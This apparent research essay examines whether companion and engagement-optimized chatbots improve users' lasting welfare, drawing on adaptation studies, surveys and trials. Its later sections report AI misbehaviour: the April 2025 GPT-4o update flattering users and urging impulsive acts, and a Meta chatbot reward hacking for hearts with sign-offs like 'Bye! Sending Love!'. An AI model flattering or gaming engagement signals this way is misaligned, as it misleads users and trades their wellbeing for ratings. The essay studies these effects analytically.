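# The long-run welfare effects of companion and engagement-optimized AI, and how to judge them

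## What is being judged, and what counts as a lasting effect on welfare?

Companion AI means chatbots that people use, or that companies design, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Engagement-optimized AI is a broader category that covers any AI product its maker has trained or tuned to raise ratings, time spent or return visits. The two overlap because a company that sells companionship usually wants its customers to come back. Many people like these products in the first sessions, but psychologists have long had reason to doubt that this early reaction shows whether people's lives go better months later. The reason is hedonic adaptation, the weakening of an emotional reaction to something that persists or keeps happening.

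### The products and their users

Replika is a typical companion product. A user creates and names a character, then talks to it as a friend or partner, in some cases for years. The best-known example of engagement optimization is a ChatGPT update from April 2025. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and the updated model flattered people so much that the company rolled it back within days. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* mentions the rollback alongside a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. The commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about their products. None of those three is mainly a companion company.

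The commission had reason to look at general assistants, because people also use them for company, and a list of companion apps would miss a good part of that behavior. Anthropic writes that its assistant Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", but describes people using it for both. Its researchers call conversations "affective" when someone brings an emotional or psychological need, from advice about a colleague to sexual roleplay. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), they also noticed that long coaching or counseling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, which was not what the user had come for.

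Survey figures for this kind of use range from 4% to 33%, largely because the surveys word the question differently. At the high end, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third said they had, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product built for companionship.

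American figures are lower when the question is narrower. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Few people use specialist companion products. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 3% of adults used Character.ai, a companion platform with many characters to choose from, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

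*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), an Elon University survey, gives a much larger American figure, classing 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". But its definition included anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves, as two-thirds of the group had. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of internet-using adults. The 5% is close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys' results differ less than their headline figures suggest.

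*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the other results. It found that 20.2% of 2,002 British adults had ever used an AI companion such as Replika or Character AI. Participants came from an online panel in which 93% had used a chatbot of some kind, compared with 58% of the UK public in an Ipsos survey the paper cites. The 20% figure is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole. Nearly a third of the companion users had tried one only once or twice.

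Young people report more of this than adults do. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In most of the countries, they were more likely to rate the AI relationship as medium than as high or low.

Using AI for company looks rarer when measured by messages than by people. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, but at the volume in that title, this is more than 45 million messages a day. Claude's share looks larger, at roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), but that figure counts requests for personal guidance, including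 advice on whether to take a job. A fair guess from all this is that between 4% and 8% of American and British adults use AI for company as more than a passing experiment, mostly through assistants not marketed as companions.

### What "better off" can mean

In an invented case, a man talks to a Replika character every evening for six months. He enjoys the conversations and renews his subscription without hesitation. He rates his life at 6 out of 10, as he did before he started. He also sees his two closest friends about half as often as he used to.

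Whether he is better off depends on how we define welfare. His experienced well-being, how he feels from moment to moment, has gone up, at least in the evenings. His life satisfaction, the overall rating he gives his life, hasn't changed. Many economists would look at his preferences instead. On their view, people are better off when they get what they want, and he plainly wants the subscription. Other people hold that goods such as friendship and autonomy (running one's own life) make a life go better regardless of their effect on mood. By that standard, he has probably lost something, unless the character counts as a friend.

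In the Elon survey, 31% of the companion group called their chatbot a friend, and 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent saw the likeness to friendship but still thought something was missing: "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." Mood questionnaires can't settle who is right. A study can count how often people see their friends, but readers have to decide how much weight to give that count.

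### What people choose and how it feels

Economists draw a related distinction between decision utility, the value that a person's choices reveal, and experienced utility, how the result of a choice feels. The two often agree, but they can differ. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, argue that neither is an adequate measure of welfare on its own.

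One objection to judging welfare by people's choices is that this assumes the choices make them better off, which is the question at issue. If whatever people choose makes them better off by definition, no choice can be a mistake, not even one made in the heat of the moment and soon regretted. Preferences also change with past consumption. If six months of using an AI product makes someone want the next conversation more, a test based on choice would count that stronger desire as proof of the product's benefit, even though the product caused it. Renewals and return visits have the same weakness as measures of welfare.

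The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed returning to Jeremy Bentham's idea of measuring pleasure and pain directly. One advantage is that an addict can count as worse off than a non-addict, however much the addict wants the drug. But Loewenstein and Ubel point out that people with serious chronic conditions often report near-normal moods because they have adapted. The researchers asked patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, how much of a hypothetical ten remaining years they would give up to have normal bowel function for the rest. The median answer was 18 months. A welfare measure based on mood alone would give almost no weight to the loss of normal bowel function.

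Loewenstein and Ubel agree that the mood measures have serious faults, but they don't think missed unhappiness is the main problem. People also care about meaning, and about being able to do things even if they never do them, and these have little effect on how anyone feels on a given day. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that evaluators will have to combine the two approaches case by case. This is untidy, but it seems right for companion AI. The man in the example could get used to seeing less of his friends, report an ordinary mood, and still be willing to give up a lot to have the friendships back.

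Existing surveys contain crude versions of both measures. For choice, the Elon researchers asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. For feeling, about three-quarters said they often or sometimes feel better after an exchange. Neither is a good measure of how someone's life is going as a whole. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked US adults in general a broader question, and the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or their relationships. The surveys covered different groups, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a person can feel better after a chat and be no happier overall.

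### Four paths over time

The date at which welfare is measured can also change whether a product seems to have helped or harmed someone. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways a person's life satisfaction might change after they start using a product. Each number is the difference, on the 0 to 10 scale, between the person's life satisfaction at that date and what it would have been then without the product.

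| Path | After one week | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gain that fades | +0.5 | 0 |
| Gain followed by a loss | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Early cost followed by a gain | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The first three rows are identical after a week, so a high first-week rating can't distinguish a product that improves people's lives from one that stops helping or ends up doing harm. At best, early ratings separate those three from the fourth, and even then a low rating could also come from a product that is bad and stays bad. Saving money and losing weight can follow the fourth path. An AI tutor that makes a student work for the answer might follow it too, as might a chatbot that keeps nudging a lonely user to phone a friend. A company that picks its models by early ratings would tend to reject such products.

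All this assumes that a rating of the product tracks the user's welfare, which it may not. Ratings do at least show that early and late reactions can differ. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some got a warm version that sought a relationship, and others got a cool, formal one. After the first session, people rated the warm version 11 points more engaging than the cool one on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm version had fallen by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cool one had risen by 0.19. Had both trends continued, the ratings would have met a little over two weeks later. They might equally have leveled off first, and the trial ended too soon to tell.

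A lasting effect is a difference, still present months later, between how someone's life is going and how it would be going without the product. An effect that depends on continued use is a separate finding from one that persists after the person stops. A gain that fades still counts towards welfare, but only for the time it lasted.

### How a trial estimates the difference

Nobody can observe the same person with and without a product at the same time, and comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute. Gallup, for instance, found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but its researchers could not say whether the loneliness led to the AI use, resulted from it, or had some other cause. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the product at random. The people who don't get it, or who get a comparison version, form the control group. With enough participants,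 the two groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the product probably caused the difference.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran such a trial in reverse, by taking the product away. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a control, one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the 14-day group. The SD measures how widely people's scores spread, and researchers use it to compare results from questionnaires with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.10 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to being less lonely than about 54% of the others. That is a small change for one person, though it could add up across many millions of users.

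The same trial found no significant effect on people's emotional state. Someone who judges welfare by how people feel from day to day would conclude that two weeks without AI made little detectable difference, but someone who values human company for its own sake would see a modest improvement.

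## Which gains and losses in well-being fade, and which last?

Two weeks without AI is too short to show whether an effect lasts. Psychologists and economists have followed people for many years through other changes, such as marriage, job loss and disability, and their results are the best guide to what tends to fade. None of this research involved chatbots, so it can apply to companion AI only by analogy.

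### The lottery winners

In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people live on a "hedonic treadmill". They thought emotion worked like smell. Someone who walks into a bakery smells the bread at first but stops noticing it within ten minutes. In the same way, a pay rise or a breakup would affect people's mood only for a while, because people judge their lives against the recent past. Later researchers used the term "set point" for the level of happiness that people return to. If the theory were right, no chatbot could raise or lower anyone's happiness for long.

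In a famous 1978 study, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralyzed in accidents with 22 controls. The winners rated themselves slightly happier than the controls, but the difference could have been chance. The injured people were less happy than the controls, though not by as much as one might expect. Later accounts simplified the result. An influential 1984 article described quadriplegics as "no less happy" than other people, according to Replication Index's review chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026).

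That was wrong. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) used the 1978 figures to calculate a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations between the injured people and the controls. If scores follow a bell curve, the average injured person was less happy than about 77% of the controls.

A bigger problem with the design was that the researchers measured everyone only once, after the event, so nobody knows how happy the injured people had been before. If outgoing, cheerful people are more likely to do the things that cause spinal injuries, the comparison understates their loss. The injured people were also happier than outsiders would have guessed, but that isn't evidence of adaptation, because the outsiders may have guessed badly.

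### Following the same people for years

Better evidence came from panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly. The German Socio-Economic Panel asks its members every year how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. When members marry or lose a job, researchers can compare their answers from before and after.

*Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) compared life satisfaction before and after marriage for 1,761 people who married during the study and stayed married. From the year before the wedding to the year after it, they averaged 0.23 points above their own earlier baseline. In later years they averaged 0.006 points below it, which is practically no difference.

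But the long-run change varied widely from person to person, with an SD of about one point, which is large on this scale. Someone who started out average and did one SD better than the typical spouse would move from the 45th percentile of life satisfaction to the 75th, while someone who did one SD worse would fall to the 23rd. Roughly equal numbers of people ended up happier and less happy than before.

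People who gained most around the wedding were usually still ahead years later (the correlation was 0.88). Early reactions overstated the average long-run gain, but they predicted well who would do best. These reactions covered three years, however, and a reaction to a first evening with a chatbot may be much less informative.

Five years later, *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, applied one method to six events, using twenty years of data from the same survey. The table gives its estimates of how far people's life satisfaction differed from their own baseline, in points on the 0 to 10 scale, holding other circumstances such as income and health constant.

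| Event | First year, men / women | Third year, men / women | Five years or more, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |
| Layoff | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |
| Marriage | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
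| Death of a spouse | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |

The researchers concluded that people adapt fully to all of these except unemployment. Men who stayed unemployed were about as dissatisfied in their fifth year (−0.85) as in their first. Women seemed to recover somewhat after four years, but that estimate is based on very few people.

The first two rows separate a layoff, which is a single event, from unemployment, which continues every day. The effect of the layoff had gone by the third year, once the researchers allowed for whether the person was working again, while the effect of unemployment lasted. Replication Index attributes most of the loss from unemployment to income. Income can't explain all of it, because Clark and colleagues still found a large loss when they held household income constant. Status, routine and a sense of purpose probably matter as well. The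 loss largely disappears when people find work. Some early studies reported lasting harm even then, but studies with better controls didn't confirm it.

"Full adaptation" means only that the later effect couldn't be distinguished from zero, or that it had changed sign. For widowed men in the third year, the estimate is −0.27, but the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 0.08 to a loss of 0.62, which would be nearly as bad as unemployment.

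The choice of baseline also matters. Lucas and colleagues found in 2003 that widows and widowers were still 0.15 points below their baseline after eight years, whereas the 2008 analysis of the same survey found that they recovered much sooner. The baselines may explain part of this disagreement, though probably not all of it. Women's life satisfaction had already dropped by half a point in the year before their husbands died, perhaps because many were caring for them. The 2003 study excluded that year from the baseline, but the 2008 study included it when estimating what came afterwards, which lowered the level widows had to reach to count as recovered.

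Men's well-being was half a point below its usual level in the year before a divorce and close to normal in the year after. Someone who measured the change from the day of the divorce would conclude that it had helped them. People may well download companion apps at a low point too, and some of them would have felt better a few months later without the app.

Marriage has the opposite problem, because many couples are already together two years before the wedding, so the "unmarried" baseline can include much of the benefit of having a partner. This may be why Replication Index treats the gain from partnership as lasting even though the gain from the wedding fades. Events also come in sequences, as PsyPost's *Happiness and life events* notes in its report on newer research, and an estimate based on marriage alone may include the effects of moving in together or having a child.

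### What is left of the set point

Diener and colleagues kept the idea of adaptation but made five changes to the treadmill theory. People usually settle above neutral after adapting; in one review, people in about three-quarters of the samples reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion. Their usual levels of well-being, or set points, differ, partly because of inborn temperament. One person can also have several set points, because pleasant emotion, unpleasant emotion and life satisfaction can move in different directions. Set points can change permanently, and people differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

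The fourth change was the most controversial. In a German sample followed for 17 years, most people's long-run level of life satisfaction was fairly stable, but 24% had a significantly different level in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more.

Disability is the best-known example of a lasting drop in well-being. Two national panels followed people for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 SD below their earlier life satisfaction, with very little recovery. Replication Index objects that many of these people were old and in failing health, so the low scores may reflect a continuing decline and be weak evidence of how a younger person adjusts.

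Later work has paid more attention to which kind of well-being an event changes. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgments of their lives than on their emotions. Researchers who track only mood could therefore conclude that an event's effect has faded when life satisfaction has not returned to its earlier level.

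### Why feelings fade

Habituation is the simplest explanation for why some gains and losses in well-being fade. Emotions respond to change, so people react less to a new house or chatbot as it becomes familiar.

Rising aspirations work differently because they change the standard by which people judge what they have. A phone that delighted its owner in 2026 looks dated in 2028, even though it does everything it used to. Replication Index cites a study of British housing in which people who moved to a three-bedroom home gained less satisfaction if they came from two bedrooms than if they came from one. Higher standards could explain the difference, but the people who came from two bedrooms also gained less space.

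If users have habituated to an AI, a new voice or character should bring back some of the pleasure. If instead their standards have risen, they will soon expect the new version as a minimum, and the old one will feel worse than it did at first.

A third explanation is attention. A new circumstance affects people's well-being while they keep thinking about it, and they think about most circumstances less once they lose interest or have made sense of what happened. The effect of unemployment may last because bills and empty mornings keep bringing it to mind. This explanation fits many of the findings, but nobody had rigorously tested attention theories when Diener and colleagues reviewed them in 2006.

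All three explanations suggest that varied experiences should fade more slowly than repetitive ones, but the evidence is thin. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?*, a research synthesis, notes that courses combining several techniques seem to work better than single techniques, and suggests variety as one reason. But such courses are also more likely to include a technique that suits a given person. Replication Index argues that the benefits of close relationships resist fading because these relationships involve continuing engagement and are central to what people want from life.

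A companion chatbot writes new sentences every day and responds to whatever has just happened to the user, which ought to slow habituation, but its manner may become predictable within weeks. The decline in ratings of the warm AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that new wording isn't enough to sustain users' first reaction.

### People forget that they will adapt

Healthy people expect serious illness to make them much more miserable than patients say they are. Loewenstein and Ubel tested one possible reason, which is that people know from experience that feelings fade but don't apply this to illness or disability unless reminded. They asked people to recall good and bad events from their own lives, and to think about whether their feelings had weakened over time and whether they had predicted this. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg,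 as this explanation predicts.

The consumer researchers Jing Wang, Nathan Novemsky and Ravi Dhar similarly found that buyers tended not to allow for declining enjoyment when they predicted how much they would like a purchase later. Yet when prompted to think about it, they believed that enjoyment fades.

When someone buys a year of an AI companion after a good first week, their confidence that it will still be a comfort in month ten partly reflects how using it feels now. Surveys that ask new users whether they expect to benefit have the same weakness.

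### When the scale moves instead of the feeling

Someone who rated a headache 6 out of 10 last year may rate an equally painful one 3 after passing a kidney stone, because "10" now means something worse to them. This is called scale shift. The person is using the answer scale differently, but it looks as if their feelings have changed.

Scale shift can make a lasting effect look like adaptation. Suppose a lonely woman starts using a companion chatbot and feels better, so she rates her mood 7 instead of 5. Over the next few months she gets used to better evenings, and her idea of a 7 rises. She goes back to answering 5, even though she feels just as good as in the first week. A researcher would conclude that the gain had faded. The same process could hide a lasting harm. Scale shift differs from rising aspirations, which would actually make her less content.

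Loewenstein and Ubel found that scale shift does happen. Older people understand "perfect health" differently from younger people, and so report less decline than they otherwise would. To test whether scale shift could explain adaptation to illness, the researchers asked patients with diabetes or emphysema, and people without the disease, to rate the quality of life it allows on a scale from 0 to 100. Both groups had first rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. Patients rated life with their disease higher than the other group did, but they didn't rate the other circumstances higher, as they should have if they had simply become more generous with the scale. Patients also ranked their own condition as less severe relative to the rest of the list, which a change in what the numbers mean can't explain, because it wouldn't change the order.

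Two more checks gave similar results. Dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their mood for a week when handheld computers prompted them at random times, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly. In a telephone survey, people with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether the caller was from their clinic or from a university and gave no sign of knowing about their illness. So they don't seem to have exaggerated their satisfaction for their doctors.

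Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that most of the adaptation is real. That seems right for chronic illness but is less certain for AI use, partly because the test with 26 circumstances compared patients with other people and didn't follow anyone over time. A study of companion users could do better by asking them to rate a few fixed descriptions of other people's lives each time they rate their own. If their ratings of those descriptions change, they are probably using the scale differently.

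### Benefits, harms and the cost of stopping

A housing experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay suggests that a product can have lasting benefits even after the pleasure it gives has faded. Researchers gave prefabricated houses to randomly chosen, very poor families living in shacks of cardboard and tin. The families' satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up, but the boost to their satisfaction with their quality of life had gone after about 28 months. The houses were presumably still doing them good. Replication Index suggests that people judge their whole lives by whatever comes to mind, and that they stop thinking about a sound roof.

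A chatbot that helped someone leave a bad job or treat a phobia could be in the same position. But the argument is too convenient if a company can use it to defend any product whose effects have disappeared. In the housing trial, researchers could measure a specific benefit that lasted. An AI company making the same case should name the benefit in advance.

People can also adapt to a harm and still be worse off for it, as the colostomy patients' answers showed. Dialysis patients valued their health even more highly, and many said they would give up more than half of their remaining years to have working kidneys.

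Harm from companion AI may be harder to see in people who start young. Replication Index cites a study in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who became disabled later, however long the second group had lived with it. One explanation is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, which is good for them. But someone who has relied on AI for company since age 12 might also say they miss nothing, and it would be hard to tell whether they had found a good substitute or had little to compare it with.

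Stopping can hurt even after well-being has returned to baseline. If people judge their lives against what they are used to, they can feel the loss of a benefit they had stopped noticing. The German data on marriage fit this. Women's life satisfaction was 0.39 points higher in the first year of marriage and 0.18 points higher in the second, but the gain had gone by the third. Widows' life satisfaction was 1.02 points lower in the first year after their loss and 0.32 points lower in the second, a total drop more than twice the total gain from marriage. The comparison is rough, because these were mostly different women and grief is more than the end of a benefit.

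Whether giving up an AI makes people better or worse off, and by how much, will depend on the product. The people who gave up AI assistants in Zhao and colleagues' trial became slightly less lonely. Someone who has talked to one Replika character every night for three years might react very differently.

### Adaptation in public policy

Since neither moods nor choices are enough on their own, Loewenstein and Ubel recommend giving people accurate information about how an outcome feels over time and then letting them decide. For public decisions, such as how much to spend on health care, they suggest that a random sample of citizens hear from experts and deliberate.

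They have some evidence that such information wouldn't make people stop caring about their circumstances. In another experiment, they randomly assigned people to do the exercise about past events or not. They then asked some people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid a disability, and others what risk of death they would accept to avoid it. The exercise had no significant effect on either answer. People can accept that they would be fairly happy with a disability and still want very much to avoid it.

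For companion AI, this approach would mean telling people, before they subscribe, how earlier users felt after six months and how much time those users spent with friends. They could then decide whether the pleasure of the first few weeks was worth the money.

Loewenstein and Ubel are cautious about how well information works, and one of Ubel's studies supports their caution. People chose between two operations for colon cancer, both of which cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died, while with the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication. More than 90% said they would prefer each of the complications to death, so the second operation should have been an easy choice. Most of them chose the first, and the researchers' attempts to correct the mistake had little success.

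## Why can user ratings and engagement misstate lasting effects?

Ubel's patients chose badly even when they were given the odds in print. AI companies learn what people want from much quicker choices, such as tapping a thumbs-up button or continuing to chat. These signals are easy to collect in large numbers, and companies use them both to train models and to decide which model to release. Most of them arrive within minutes, so a company can know a lot about users' first reactions but very little about how they adapt afterward.

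### From a tap to a changed model

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply and pick a heart emoji, which they do for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how researchers at Meta trained a version of the company's Llama model to earn more of these hearts.

The researchers first collected a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a 1 if the reply got a heart or a 0 if it didn't. They used these to train a second, smaller AI model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They then used its estimates in place of users' ratings, because users could never rate as many replies as training requires.

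In the last step, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one. Besides hearts, training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, which two other reward models scored, and a penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behavior.

The helpfulness model learned from choices between two replies, which is the other common kind of feedback. Here the reward model gives each reply a score, r, and the gap between the scores sets the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first reply:

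P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The predicted chance that a person will choose one response over another is 50% when the two have equal scores and 73% when the first scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

A heart records how someone felt just after reading a reply, but the training example doesn't record how that person was doing a month later. The reward model therefore can't learn to predict lasting effects, and the chatbot can't learn about them from the reward model. A reply that comforts a lonely user earns the same score as one that also gets her to phone her sister, as long as both get a heart. The examples also don't record how many conversations a user has had, so the average combines newcomers' delight with regulars' boredom.

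In a live test with at least a million messages per version, a chatbot trained with a small weight on users' heart reactions got 9.7% more of them, and one trained with a larger weight got 28% more. The replies became more positive and "bubbly", while scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and under heavy training the model began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Engineers call it reward hacking when a score rises without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure.

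Companies can also skip ratings and learn from users' behavior. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from users' interactions with the companion app Chai and used it to discard low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of people who keep using the app, rose by more than 30%. They ran these tests on groups of 10,000 new users, who had had the least time to adapt.

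### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause.

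OpenAI trains its chatbot with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from thumbs ratings, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

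Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks, including an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. The small group who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good too. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It launched the model based on the favorable results despite the testers' impressions.

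OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, choices between replies and usage. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that uses the same ratings. The expert testers didn't rely on these measures, which may be why they noticed a problem.

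However, the case is weak evidence about lasting welfare. The model was out for only a few days, and neither account includes measurements of how its users fared afterwards. The episode shows that good ratings can hide a fault that a few attentive people notice at once. A fault that takes three months to appear would be harder to catch, since the testers would miss it too.

### How a short test can pick the wrong version

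Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a companion chatbot. Version A gives users 10 points of pleasure at first, but this halves every two weeks as they get used to it. Version B gives a steady 2 points. In a one-week test, A averages about 8.5 points and wins easily.

If a week at 1 point counts as one unit of pleasure, A's running total after t weeks is (20 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/2)), and B's is 2t.

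| End of week | A's pleasure at that point | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 21.6 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 28.6 | 28 |
| 26 | about 0 | 28.9 | 52 |
| 52 | about 0 | 28.9 | 104 |

B's total passes A's after about 14 weeks, and by the end of a year B has given more than three times as much pleasure. A longer test might still favor A, which averages 5.4 points to B's 2 over four weeks, although the weekly figures would show A's falling fast.

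The result depends heavily on what A's pleasure fades to, and also on how quickly it fades. If it leveled off at 2 points instead of dropping towards zero, B would never catch up. If it dropped towards zero with a half-life of four weeks, B would need about 29 weeks to overtake A. The example also assumes that everyone keeps using the product and rating it. In practice, bored users leave, so A's third-month ratings would come mostly from the people who still enjoy it.

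### Wanting more without liking more

Research on reward in the brain suggests that people sometimes keep coming back to things they no longer enjoy much. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. A company that watches for departures instead of relying on ratings could therefore miss bored users who stay.

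In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and drinking of their own accord. Yet the rats licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They still liked sugar but had stopped wanting it. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

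Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on the difference between wanting and liking in 1993. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, so reminders of the drug make them want it more and more, regardless of any change in how much they like it. This change can last for years after they stop. In a ten-year study of drinkers, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button that delivered a dose too small for them to feel, while insisting that it was worthless. Their engagement would have been high even though they would have rated the button very poorly.

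A return visit shows that someone sought out a product, so it measures wanting more directly than liking. If a companion app increased only wanting, people would use it more without enjoying it more. Notifications might act as reminders, and not knowing what the character will say next might strengthen the urge to return. Rats are more attracted to a signal that predicts food half the time than to one that always predicts it.

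Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory for drugs, not chatbots. They later extended it to gambling and other behavior, largely because brain scans of people with these problems showed similar reactions. They also cite patients with Parkinson's disease, up to 45% of whom may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or use the internet, when they take certain drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. But most people who try even heroin don't become addicted. And according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, with addiction the best-known exception. So for most people on most days, opening an app again probably means that they like it. Only trials that measure both wanting and liking in AI users can show how often the two differ.

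### Chips and salad

People can also overuse a product without anything like addiction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. A guest who had eaten all the salad would have welcomed a refill. The host can't tell these cases apart just by watching how much people eat.

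Their mathematical model treats each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive, while "system 2" thinks ahead, and the researchers count only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos; with a chatbot, each reply could be an item. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as it is still interested.
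- W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants to go on.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without thinking.

A session starts with a stretch that the user is glad of. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This stretch lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. So:

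average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

More hooks (a higher p) make sessions longer and users worse off. If a visit would do more harm than good on average, system 2 keeps the user off the platform. The table gives an example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
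| Some hooks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Many hooks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As many hooks as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too many hooks | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (users quit) | 0 |
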